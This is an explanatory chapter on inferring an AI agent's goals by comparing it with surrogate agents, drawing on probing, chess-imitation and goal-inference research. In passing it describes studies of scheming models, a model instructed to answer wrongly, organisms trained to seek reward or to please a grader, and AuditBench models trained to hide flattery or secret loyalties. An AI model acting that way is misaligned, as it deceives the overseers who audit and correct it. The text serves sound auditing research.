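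Machine-learning researchers have used control tasks in a similar way to study probes. A probe may be accurate because the network it reads contains the information, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed training a second probe on random labels to tell these apart. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

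selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Subtracting control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy has also given a misleading result. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the network contains no information useful for the control task.

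*Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* argues against using a negative control to adjust an estimate, because measurement error in either quantity distorts the result, and recommends treating the control as one piece of evidence among several. The 5 points in the example are likewise best treated as a rough indication that the goal explains little.

An investigator must also use the goals themselves to work out which tests are controls, because weak surrogates would have made the highway on-ramp look like a control test.

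Despite these difficulties, leaving out controls is riskier than including them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that many studies of whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals their developers do not want, lack adequate control conditions. It compares these studies to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which lost credibility after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

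Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. As a control, the researchers also gave the model different instructions. The model readily gave the right answers under the control instructions, so its wrong answers did not come from ignorance.

### Shrink the test until an exact planner can solve it

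An exact planner finds the best possible behavior for a given reward function, so it has no gaps in skill. It is usually too slow for the full test, but the investigator can run it on a version with fewer rooms and objects and compare its behavior with the surrogates'.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the investigator generates 200 small mazes containing doors and keys. Exact planners for the coin and the gem choose different first moves in 20 mazes, while the trained surrogates do so in 70. At least 50 of the surrogates' disagreements therefore come from their own mistakes. If the exact planners instead differed in 70 mazes and the surrogates in only 20, the surrogates would be missing most of the difference between the goals.

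Often several moves are equally good, and the planner picks among them arbitrarily, so the investigator should count a disagreement between planners only when no move is best for both goals.

At the junction, this check would show that the gem surrogate is weak, because an exact planner for the gem fetches the key every time, even in a maze with one door and one key.

Chess *tablebases* act as an exact planner for positions with few pieces by storing perfect play for every such position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses them to define an error as a move that worsens the result a player could have guaranteed. The study covers only positions with at most six pieces, and tablebases for seven require more than 100 terabytes. Adding one object to a maze can similarly increase the resources an exact planner needs.

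The check's main weakness is that behavior in small tests may not carry over to large ones. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used perfect solvers to evaluate game-playing agents in Connect Four, which has about a trillion positions, and in Hex on a 7-by-7 board. They measured each agent's *regret*, which is the value of the best move minus the value of the move the agent chose. Perfect play has a regret of 0.

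One of Boige and colleagues' agents looked only one move ahead. Against an AlphaZero-style program that ran 512 simulations per move, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (all losses) to 1 (all wins). In the larger games of Othello and 9-by-9 Go, the same method lost to a different search-based program. Because the opponents differed, these results don't isolate the effect of game size, but an investigator who had seen only the small games might have judged deep search unnecessary. The researchers had no exact solver for the larger games, so they couldn't tell how far either program was from perfect play.

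Shrinking a test can also remove the feature that separates the goals. A shortcut that saves time only over long distances will not appear in a small maze. The investigator can look for such effects by testing several sizes. In another invented example, the surrogates differ from the exact planner on 2% of moves in 5-by-5 mazes, 6% in 7-by-7 mazes and 15% in 9-by-9 mazes. They would probably differ on even more moves at full size.

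An inexact planner can still identify some faulty tests. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) give an agent and an independent search program the same task. If the agent fails where the program succeeds, they attribute the failure to the agent. If the program finds no safe solution, for example because hazards block every route to the goal, they attribute the failure to the environment. Similarly, if a gem is unreachable, a target's failure to reach it is not evidence about whether the target wants gems. But their program limits how deeply it searches, so it may miss a solution that a more capable agent would find.

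### How far results from small models carry over

Training at several budgets can't show whether a trend among weak surrogates continues up to the target's level. The most encouraging evidence comes from language models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on 10 different sets of training data. They measured each model's *loss* on six test sets. Loss is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct text.

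Training data that lowered the loss of a small model generally also lowered the loss of the largest one. The correlation was high even for models trained with 175 times less compute. For the smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, the correlation remained high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets.

The small models were sometimes informative even when they answered no better than chance. This is possible because loss can change when accuracy doesn't. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 20% to 24% but still gives a wrong answer a higher probability, its accuracy stays the same and its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.43. A weak surrogate's action probabilities might be informative in the same way. If training on the gem reward raises the probability of picking up the key from 2% to 5%, the surrogate may be starting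 to learn a strategy it can't yet carry out.

But Khaddaj and colleagues predicted which training data would give the larger model a lower loss, not what it would write, and this is much simpler than predicting a strategy. Loss averages over many predictions, so small improvements add up smoothly, whereas an agent's strategy may depend on one decision, such as whether to stop on the ramp. Even for loss, the correlation was less reliable on individual SQuAD questions than on their average. The large and small models also shared a training method, while a surrogate may differ from the target in much more than size.

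Predictions become harder when the outcome is success at a task. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose steadily with more training data in large models, but was noisy and tended to fall in a model with 1 billion parameters. Their predictions were much better when they measured how much probability the small model assigned to a worked solution from a far stronger model, giving more weight to the steps that mattered most. This improved forecasts of benchmark scores for models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters.

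An investigator would struggle to copy this method because it requires an example of competent behavior for each goal. An investigator who had a competent gem-seeker to learn from would not need the weak surrogate.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains why experiments on small models alone can't establish that their results carry over. It analyzes such experiments as measuring the effect of a treatment, a change to how a model is trained. A predicted difference is also the effect of a treatment. The treatment is replacing the coin reward with the gem reward, and the outcome is how often the agent turns right.

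With enough small surrogates, the investigator can measure this effect accurately and be confident that the reward caused it. To apply the result to the target, they must also assume *external validity*:

effect with the target's training = effect with the surrogates' training

Small surrogates provide information only about the right-hand side, no matter how many the investigator trains. Suppose the predicted difference is 0.02 for networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. At 100 million parameters, the difference could still be 0.02, or it could jump to 0.90.

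König and colleagues allow that small experiments can be useful. They cite a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But they cite several reports that such predictions fail when the mix of training data changes. In their view, a field can learn over time which results tend to carry over to larger models. Researchers understand fairly well how loss after initial training carries over, but they have no comparable record for the strategies of agents with different goals.

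An investigator could test the prediction directly by writing down what the small surrogates imply, then training a much larger pair, one for each of the two leading goals. If the prediction fails, the small surrogates were misleading. If it holds, the investigator can trust the trend up to the size of the larger pair, which may still be well short of the target agent.

### Keep, repair or drop the test

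Before running the target on the discriminating test, the investigator should decide whether the predicted difference comes from the goals or from weak surrogates, because it is tempting to find fault with a test after an unwelcome result. Checks that require no new training take the least work, so they should come first.

1. Score every surrogate under every candidate reward. If another surrogate beats one on its own reward, **repair** the loser by taking the better policy and training it further on that reward.
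2. Compare the surrogates with exact planners on small versions of the test. If the planners agree where the surrogates differ, **repair** the surrogates, and **drop** the test if the difference then disappears.
3. Run the target and the surrogates on matched control tests. If the target disagrees with them there about as often as they disagree with each other on the discriminating test, look for the missing skill in the skill profile. **Repair** the surrogates if training can supply that skill, and otherwise **drop** the test.
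4. Train the surrogates at three or more budgets. **Drop** the test if the predicted difference shrinks toward zero. If it is still growing or has changed direction, train for longer.
5. **Keep** the test if the difference has the same direction and a similar size at the two largest budgets and has passed the other checks. Record the largest budget and the largest exactly solved maze along with the result, so that readers can judge how far the target lies beyond them.

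## Fitting surrogates to the target's skill

When a predicted difference comes from a weak surrogate, the investigator can train the surrogate for longer, but it may still have different strengths from the target. The alternative is to fit each surrogate to the target's skill, so that it makes the mistakes the target would make with that goal, and no others. Methods range from adjusting a single number to copying the agent's behavior directly. The more flexible methods can represent more kinds of limitation, but most need more data about the target.

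### Evidence from chess

Chess is a good test of whether matching skill matters, because players have numerical ratings and websites record huge numbers of their games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often various programs chose the move a person had played. They used nine sets of about 500,000 positions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900.

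Weakening a strong engine did not make it play like a weaker person. The researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, which is the usual way to make an engine beatable. Every limited version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted best, although it played far better than they did. Its accuracy peaked at 41.1% of moves. For Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, versions from early in training predicted worse than later ones. The weakest version listed peaked at 26.3% and the strongest at 46.0%.

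The researchers then trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million games by people in one rating band. Each network predicted moves best for players near its own band, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. Adding a search, which normally makes a chess program stronger, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Pairs of Maia networks chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, more often than any of them matched Stockfish or Leela. A surrogate that wins as often as the target may therefore still make quite different moves.

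Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. They compared the programs on three groups of players:

| Program | Weakest group | Middle group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia for players rated 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
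| Maia for players rated 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia for players rated 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Choosing the wrong Maia network lowers accuracy by 3 points for the weakest group and by more than 7 for the strongest. Maia-2 is only slightly more accurate than the best separate network in each group, but it is much more consistent across levels. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the separate networks. An investigator who trains every surrogate separately may mistake similar erratic differences for differences between goals. Maia-2 avoids much of this inconsistency by sharing weights across levels. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), the same weights serve all 11 rating categories, and the rating changes how the network processes the features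 of a position.

An investigator needs more than a count of correct guesses, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of each action. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also objects that the count ignores the natural variability of human play. Tang and colleagues also report *perplexity*, the reciprocal of the typical probability that a model gives to the move a person played. Maia-2 lowered the best perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07, which raises the typical probability from 21.4% to 24.6%. Over 40 moves, this small improvement multiplies the probability of the whole game by about 245. If an investigator used the better model as the surrogate for one goal and the worse model for another, the difference between the models alone could shift the odds by that factor.

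According to *Matilda* (2026), the latest version, Maia-3, is the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matched 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the original Maia networks 51.6%. Better skill matching does not explain the whole gain, because Maia-3 also takes the seven previous positions as input, which substantially raises its accuracy.

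These players presumably all wanted to win. The chess results therefore show that matching skill improves predictions of behavior when the goal is known, but not whether it helps identify an unknown goal.

### Fitting one number

The simplest method adjusts a single measure of skill for each candidate goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how well a goal predicts an agent's actions after allowing for imperfect skill. The calculation has three steps:

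1. For every average score that an agent could reach under the candidate reward function, find the most random policy that reaches it. This policy assumes nothing about the agent except its score.
2. Among these policies, pick the one that gives the agent's actions the highest average log probability.
3. Subtract the average log probability that random guessing would give.

For a single decision, the policies in step 1 are Boltzmann-rational, so step 2 consists of fitting the rationality coefficient β. For a sequence of decisions, the policies are a close variant of Boltzmann-rational ones. The method needs only recorded runs and a model of the environment.

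Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

Doubling the reward does not change the result, because the fitted β halves. A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, since a policy that aims for low reward predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the result negative for agents that do worse than chance. Comparisons between goals need this sign, because without it "wants the gem" and "avoids the gem" will tie.

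Fitting β corrects the error with the clumsy gem-seeker, which looked like a coin-seeker because it turned right 65% of the time. Suppose the competent gem surrogate, which turns right 95% of the time, and the coin surrogate, which does so 60% of the time, both start with β = 1. Lowering the gem surrogate's β to 0.21 brings its rate to 65%, and raising the coin surrogate's β to 1.53 brings its rate to 65% too. The two goals now fit equally well, so the test can't distinguish them. A free skill parameter can therefore make almost any failure to pursue a goal look like a lack of skill.

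A second test can separate the goals if the same β has to fit both tests. Suppose at another junction the original coin surrogate turns left 95% of the time and the original gem surrogate 60%. With the fitted β values, these rates become 99% and 52%. The investigator can also estimate β from skill tests that do not depend on the goal, then hold β fixed.

### A planner that stops early

A single β cannot represent an agent that solves easy mazes perfectly but fails when the key is far away. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead model the agent as a planner with a limited search. The planner draws a random budget, the number of situations it can examine before acting. It searches from its current position, usually favoring situations that seem close to the goal. When the budget runs out, it follows its partial plan,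 then draws a new budget and plans again.

The observer keeps ten guesses for each goal, each pairing the goal with a partial plan. After every step, the observer extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step. Since the assumed planner sometimes produces plans that lead to dead ends, the observer can infer a goal from a failed attempt. In one maze, an agent used up a key on the first door on the way to a blue gem, without realizing that it needed two other keys. The method correctly inferred that it wanted the blue gem.

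Tan and colleagues compared this method with Boltzmann-rational surrogates that try to compute the best action in every situation. In mazes with keys and three gems, the limited planner ranked the true goal first in 74% of runs after a quarter of the path. The Boltzmann surrogates stayed at chance, 33%, because their calculation did not converge. When the researchers gave these surrogates the observed paths in advance, to focus their calculation on the relevant situations, they reached 44% after a quarter of the path and 80% after three quarters. In a taxi game small enough to solve fully, the ordinary Boltzmann surrogates outperformed the limited planner, 92% to 67%, after three quarters of the path.

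The imperfect paths in this comparison came from the same planner that the observer assumed, which favors the method. Tan and colleagues therefore also observed agents that planned differently. These are the results for the mazes with keys and gems, after three quarters of the path:

| Observed agent | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|
| Same planner as assumed | 73% |
| Gives up its searches much sooner | 53% |
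| Estimates distances through the maze better | 90% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 58% |
| Optimal | 80% |
| Five people | 79% |

The method was more accurate when the agent planned better than the assumed planner. This is encouraging for an investigator with weak surrogates, but the gap was mild. The assumed planner already accounted for what keys do, and the better agents only reached the gems more efficiently, whereas the weak gem surrogate at the junction cannot plan to fetch a key at all.

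### Inferring the budget along with the goal

Tan and colleagues chose the distribution of search budgets in advance, whereas Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer it together with the goal. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. A planner with a limited budget would make this switch, but a Boltzmann-rational planner would not, because it considers only how good each action is and the path to the orange star is no longer than before.

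The probability of an action is a sum over the possible budgets b:

P(action | goal) = Σ P(b) × P(action | goal, b)

Each term is the probability of the action if the planner stops after b steps, multiplied by the probability that its budget is b steps. The sum takes little extra computation when the planner improves its answer step by step, because the investigator can record the results for every budget from 1 to 20 steps in a single 20-step run.

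At the junction, the weak and competent gem surrogates can represent a short and a long budget for the same goal. Suppose the two budgets are equally probable and the target keeps the same one throughout. If the target wants the gem, the probability of five right turns is 0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.39, compared with 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, if it wants the coin. The odds are about 5 to 1 for the gem, whereas the weak surrogate alone gave 243 to 1 for the coin. Jacob and colleagues use a slightly different version, in which the agent draws a new budget for each action and the method learns how often the agent draws each one.

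They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Routes.** Five simulated agents, with budgets from 1 to 20 steps, walked through mazes with five exits of unknown value. The method predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model.
- **Utterances.** In almost 47,000 rounds of a game, one person described a color so that another could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret the words. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the method identified the intended color 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the Boltzmann model was slightly ahead, by 83.5% to 82.7%.
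- **Chess.** The method predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. A rival model that fitted a different search parameter predicted 43.77%, and plain imitation without search predicted 42.06%.

In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating and the time allowed for the game, and in the color game the weakest players seemed to use no extra rounds of reasoning. But knowing an agent's budget is not enough to identify its goal. In the mazes, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the values it inferred for the exits, even though the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumed. The chess test did not involve goal inference, because the researchers assumed that players wanted to win.

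### Estimating expertise and preferences together

An investigator can also treat every combination of goal and skill level as a separate hypothesis. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, apply Bayes' rule to all the combinations at once:

P(goal, skill | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | goal, skill) × P(goal) × P(skill)

Adding up the results for one goal over all skill levels gives that goal's probability. Orseau and colleagues did much the same when they averaged over ε.

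Carreno-Medrano and colleagues simulated people steering a robot across maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. Each person had preferences about the zones and one of six levels of expertise, which determined how random their steering was. Estimating expertise and preferences together usually identified the broad level of expertise after about 5 runs and the preferences after about 15. When the researchers instead assumed a single wrong level of expertise, the error in the estimated value of each situation was about 100 times larger. This comparison was harsh because they deliberately chose a level far from the true one, for example by treating a novice as an expert.

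Conversely, when the researchers assumed the wrong preferences, they misjudged the person's expertise because they counted deliberate choices as errors.

The inferred preferences were furthest from the true ones for novices, yet the error in the estimated values was close to zero. Someone who steers almost at random behaves similarly whatever they want, so different preferences can explain the same runs. A small error in the estimated values is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled agent with the inferred preferences would do.

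Joint estimation also depends on the list of hypotheses. The error in the estimated values was about six times larger when the list didn't include the true combination of preferences and expertise. Searching over continuous ranges of both reduced this problem but took more computation.

### Learning the planner from known goals

All these methods assume a particular kind of limitation. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) instead tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards to reproduce the demonstrator's policy. They then froze the network and, on 1,000 further maps, adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's.

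There were 12 simulated demonstrators. Six always chose what seemed to them the best action. One of these was optimal and the others had biases, such as looking only a short way ahead or overestimating the chance of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents. To judge an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

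| Planner used to infer the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy version of it | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the demonstrator | 86.9% | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87.3% | 8.5% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 73.9% | 90.7% | 79.7% |
| Exact planner, assuming a near-optimal agent | 98.1% | 8.7% | 71.9% |

The design separates two sources of error. The three networks have the same architecture and differ only in whose behavior they learned, so the gaps between their averages measure the effect of a wrong assumption about the demonstrator, which lowers the average by 10 to 22 points. When the demonstrator is optimal, the exact planner and the network trained on an optimal agent both make the right assumption, so the gap of about 11 points between them measures the loss from approximate planning.

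Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. Their detailed results support this only for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged about 96% despite ignoring every bias, and the learned planner averaged 87%. For the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner averaged 48% and the learned planner 92%. Failing to allow for randomness did far more harm than approximation or an unmodeled bias.

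The researchers also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator was competent. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest, this failed: an agent optimizing the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. But this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on maps with rearranged walls 72.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the planner learned from known rewards. An investigator who selected surrogates only by how well they predict behavior could therefore choose a method that gets the goal almost entirely wrong.

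An investigator can assign known goals to an AI system by prompting or fine-tuning it. This method relies on the target planning the same way, and trying as hard, for an assigned goal as for its own.

### Imitating the target itself

For each candidate goal, Elhadad and colleagues collect runs in which the agent pursues that goal and train a network to choose the same actions, without explicitly modeling the planner. Given a new run, they pick the goal whose network's actions have the smallest average squared difference from the observed actions. In their grid tests, the simplest form of imitation needed seven example runs and about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with about 300 seconds for a surrogate trained on rewards.

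The benefit depended on how efficiently the agent behaved. These F-scores are for runs in which the first 30% of the path was visible:

| Agent's behavior | Candidate goals | Trained on rewards | Simple imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Needless turns | 4 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Needless turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Shortest path | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Shortest path | 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
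| Shortest path | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

When the agent took the shortest path, the reward-trained surrogates beat simple imitation in all nine combinations of goals and visibility. These surrogates already behaved like the agent, and seven examples could not improve on that. With six goals and 30% of the path visible, a more elaborate form of imitation, in which the surrogate practices in the environment, scored 0.92 and beat the reward-trained surrogates. Each score is an average of only ten tests, and many scores varied widely across tests, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

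In chess, imitating one individual can take far more data. *Matilda* reports that fine-tuning a Maia network on a single player's games adds 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy but requires at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the unmodified network is often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning of Maia-2 on a small number of games added only half a percentage point. Its own method, Maia4All, starts from a profile based on similar players and needs only about 20 games from the new player, though it first needs about 2,500 games from each comparison player. An investigator with plenty of data on related AI systems might similarly start from the one most like the target.

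The main obstacle is that every example must have a known goal. Elhadad and colleagues could tell their simulated agent where to go. An investigator who already had reliable examples of the target pursuing each candidate goal of its own accord would have answered much of the question. Assigned goals can supply examples, but only if the target pursues them as it would pursue its own.

### When the surrogate is already at its best

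An investigator can easily weaken a capable surrogate by cutting its search short or adding noise, but neither adjustment can make a surrogate better than its planner allows. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg chose chess partly because programs already played better than people, so the programs' limits would not prevent them from matching any human skill level. An investigator studying a highly capable AI system usually has a surrogate that is weaker than the target.

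Suppose that even the gem surrogate's longest search fails to reveal what the key does, and that the surrogate turns right 20% of the time at every budget. Summing over budgets then also gives 20%, and five right turns again produce odds of 243 to 1 for the coin. Adjusting β does not help either, because the surrogate assigns left a higher value than right, and no positive β makes it turn right more than half the time. A negative β would, but it would imply that the target is trying to avoid the gem.

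A model trained on human games has a similar limit. Maia-3 represents a player's rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. A user could enter 4000, but the strongest human players are rated around 3000, so the training games contain no examples of how a 4000-rated player moves.

If the best fit is at the largest budget allowed, the surrogate may be too weak, and the investigator should raise the limit and fit again. If the estimate moves to the new limit each time, the target probably plans further than the surrogate can. This check doesn't work when the surrogate behaves the same way at every budget, so the investigator still needs the separate skill tests.

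## Building surrogates from copies of the target model

Adjusting a surrogate's search depth or randomness can't give it a skill that its planner lacks. If the target is a language model, the investigator can avoid this problem by copying the target once for each candidate goal and fine-tuning each copy to pursue that goal. The copies start with exactly the target's skills, so there is no capability gap before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can create one if it changes a copy's skills as well as its goal.

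Researchers already build such models, called *model organisms*, by training a language model to have a known trait or goal. They usually do this for another purpose, often to test whether auditing methods can discover the trait.

### From copy to surrogate

1. Copy the target once for each candidate goal. To save compute, the investigator can leave the original weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged and train a small set of additional weights for each copy, called a LoRA adapter.

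2. Instill the goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made three model organisms from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. One was meant to please the user, one OpenAI's leadership, and one the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. They first instructed the model to serve one party in tasks where the parties wanted different things, and kept the runs in which its final action suited that party. The model then rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten runs. Because the examples came from the model itself, they showed the goal pursued with roughly the model's own skill.

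3. Verify the goal on tasks that were not in the training data. Højmark and colleagues checked both what each organism did in new tasks and which party it claimed to favor when asked.

4. Verify that other skills survive, by giving the copies and the target the same goal-independent skill tests. The investigator can also fine-tune one extra copy in the same way on material that has nothing to do with any candidate goal. Any difference between this copy and the target comes from the fine-tuning process itself.

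5. Compare the target with the copies on tests where the copies differ, and update the odds as before.

### Whether a model is the best predictor of itself

A copy of the target may predict its behavior better than a stronger model trained only on records of that behavior. *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence for this. The researchers fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character it would write. They fine-tuned a second model on the same record of the first model's behavior. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, even when the second was stronger overall. It also continued to predict itself accurately after the researchers changed its behavior. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

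Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has *privileged access* to its own behavior, meaning information that an outside observer cannot get from the record. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that a model predicts itself well because it is most similar to itself. They asked 21 open-weight models questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities.

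*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but attributes this to the concepts a model has learned rather than to any awareness of its own processing.

Later experiments conflict on whether the advantage exists. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior were more useful for predicting it than explanations from other model families, even when the other models were stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reported privileged access in leading models. But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage and concluded that the explaining model's general capability mattered at least as much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a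 prompt would change a model's behavior. After training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

The broadest test so far found that models predict their own behavior poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, covering traits such as giving in to a user's pushback or breaking rules. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their actual behavior. The correlation was 0.28 when the researchers asked about AI agents in general, and 0.35 when they used other models' predictions about themselves.

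This dispute matters less for surrogate comparison, because the investigator can run a copy instead of asking it what it would do. Song and colleagues' result even favors copies, since it suggests that similarity makes one model a good guide to another. Blandfort and Pawar also tried predicting each model's behavior from the average behavior of the others. This worked fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.53, but on two evaluations of whether agents break a policy, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.38. Models differed most on these agentic tasks, so a surrogate from another family would probably be least reliable there.

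A fine-tuned copy is no longer identical to the target, though. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at predicting that behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before the change. In *Introspective Coupling*, however, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that models trained to explain the predictions of similar models often explained their own current behavior more faithfully than that of the models they had trained on, but only if the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behavior throughout.

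### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) carried out the second and third steps on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 model organisms spanning 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation, or having a secret geopolitical loyalty. The main set began as copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and played PRISM-4, an assistant from a company called Nexus Research, both fictional.

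The researchers trained half of the organisms on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Many of the models readily admitted to the behavior, so the researchers used one of two methods to train them not to. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of instilling them and the two ways of hiding them gives the 56 models.

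To verify each behavior, the researchers generated 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and had another language model score the responses. Every organism showed its behavior more than the unmodified Llama did.

How easily a behavior was discovered depended on how it had been instilled. With the most effective tool, an auditing agent identified the behavior in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. Its success rate across all the models was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. An investigator who builds surrogates should therefore instill every candidate goal by the same method, or a difference between methods may look like a difference between goals.

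### Damage from fine-tuning

A copy starts out as capable as the target, but fine-tuning can make it less so. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal research note, tested model organisms from three collections, including AuditBench. Most still did well on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but they generally followed instructions less accurately than the models they came from. Almost all also scored much lower on preference coherence, which rises with capability in ordinary models. If a copy has the gem as its goal but chooses erratically, predictions based on it will understate how strongly a target with that goal would pursue the gem.

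Some organisms also stopped reasoning properly. Many recent models reason in a marked block before they answer. One AuditBench model, trained from Qwen 3 14B to defer to users, used this block correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before fine-tuning. In other cases it filled the block with junk text or left it out. When Arcadia Alignment forced it to open the block, it still seemed to reason effectively, so it had kept the skill but often didn't use it.

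A failure of this kind could ruin the locked-room test. Suppose a copy that wants the gem goes right, to fetch the key, 95% of the time when it reasons and 20% when it doesn't. If it reasons in 56% of runs, it goes right in 62% of them overall (0.56 × 0.95 + 0.44 × 0.20). The coin surrogate goes right 60% of the time, so the predicted difference is only two percentage points.

Training material also appeared in unrelated answers. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 responses from the Qwen models trained on documents and found that 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt. One organism, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, answered that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating.

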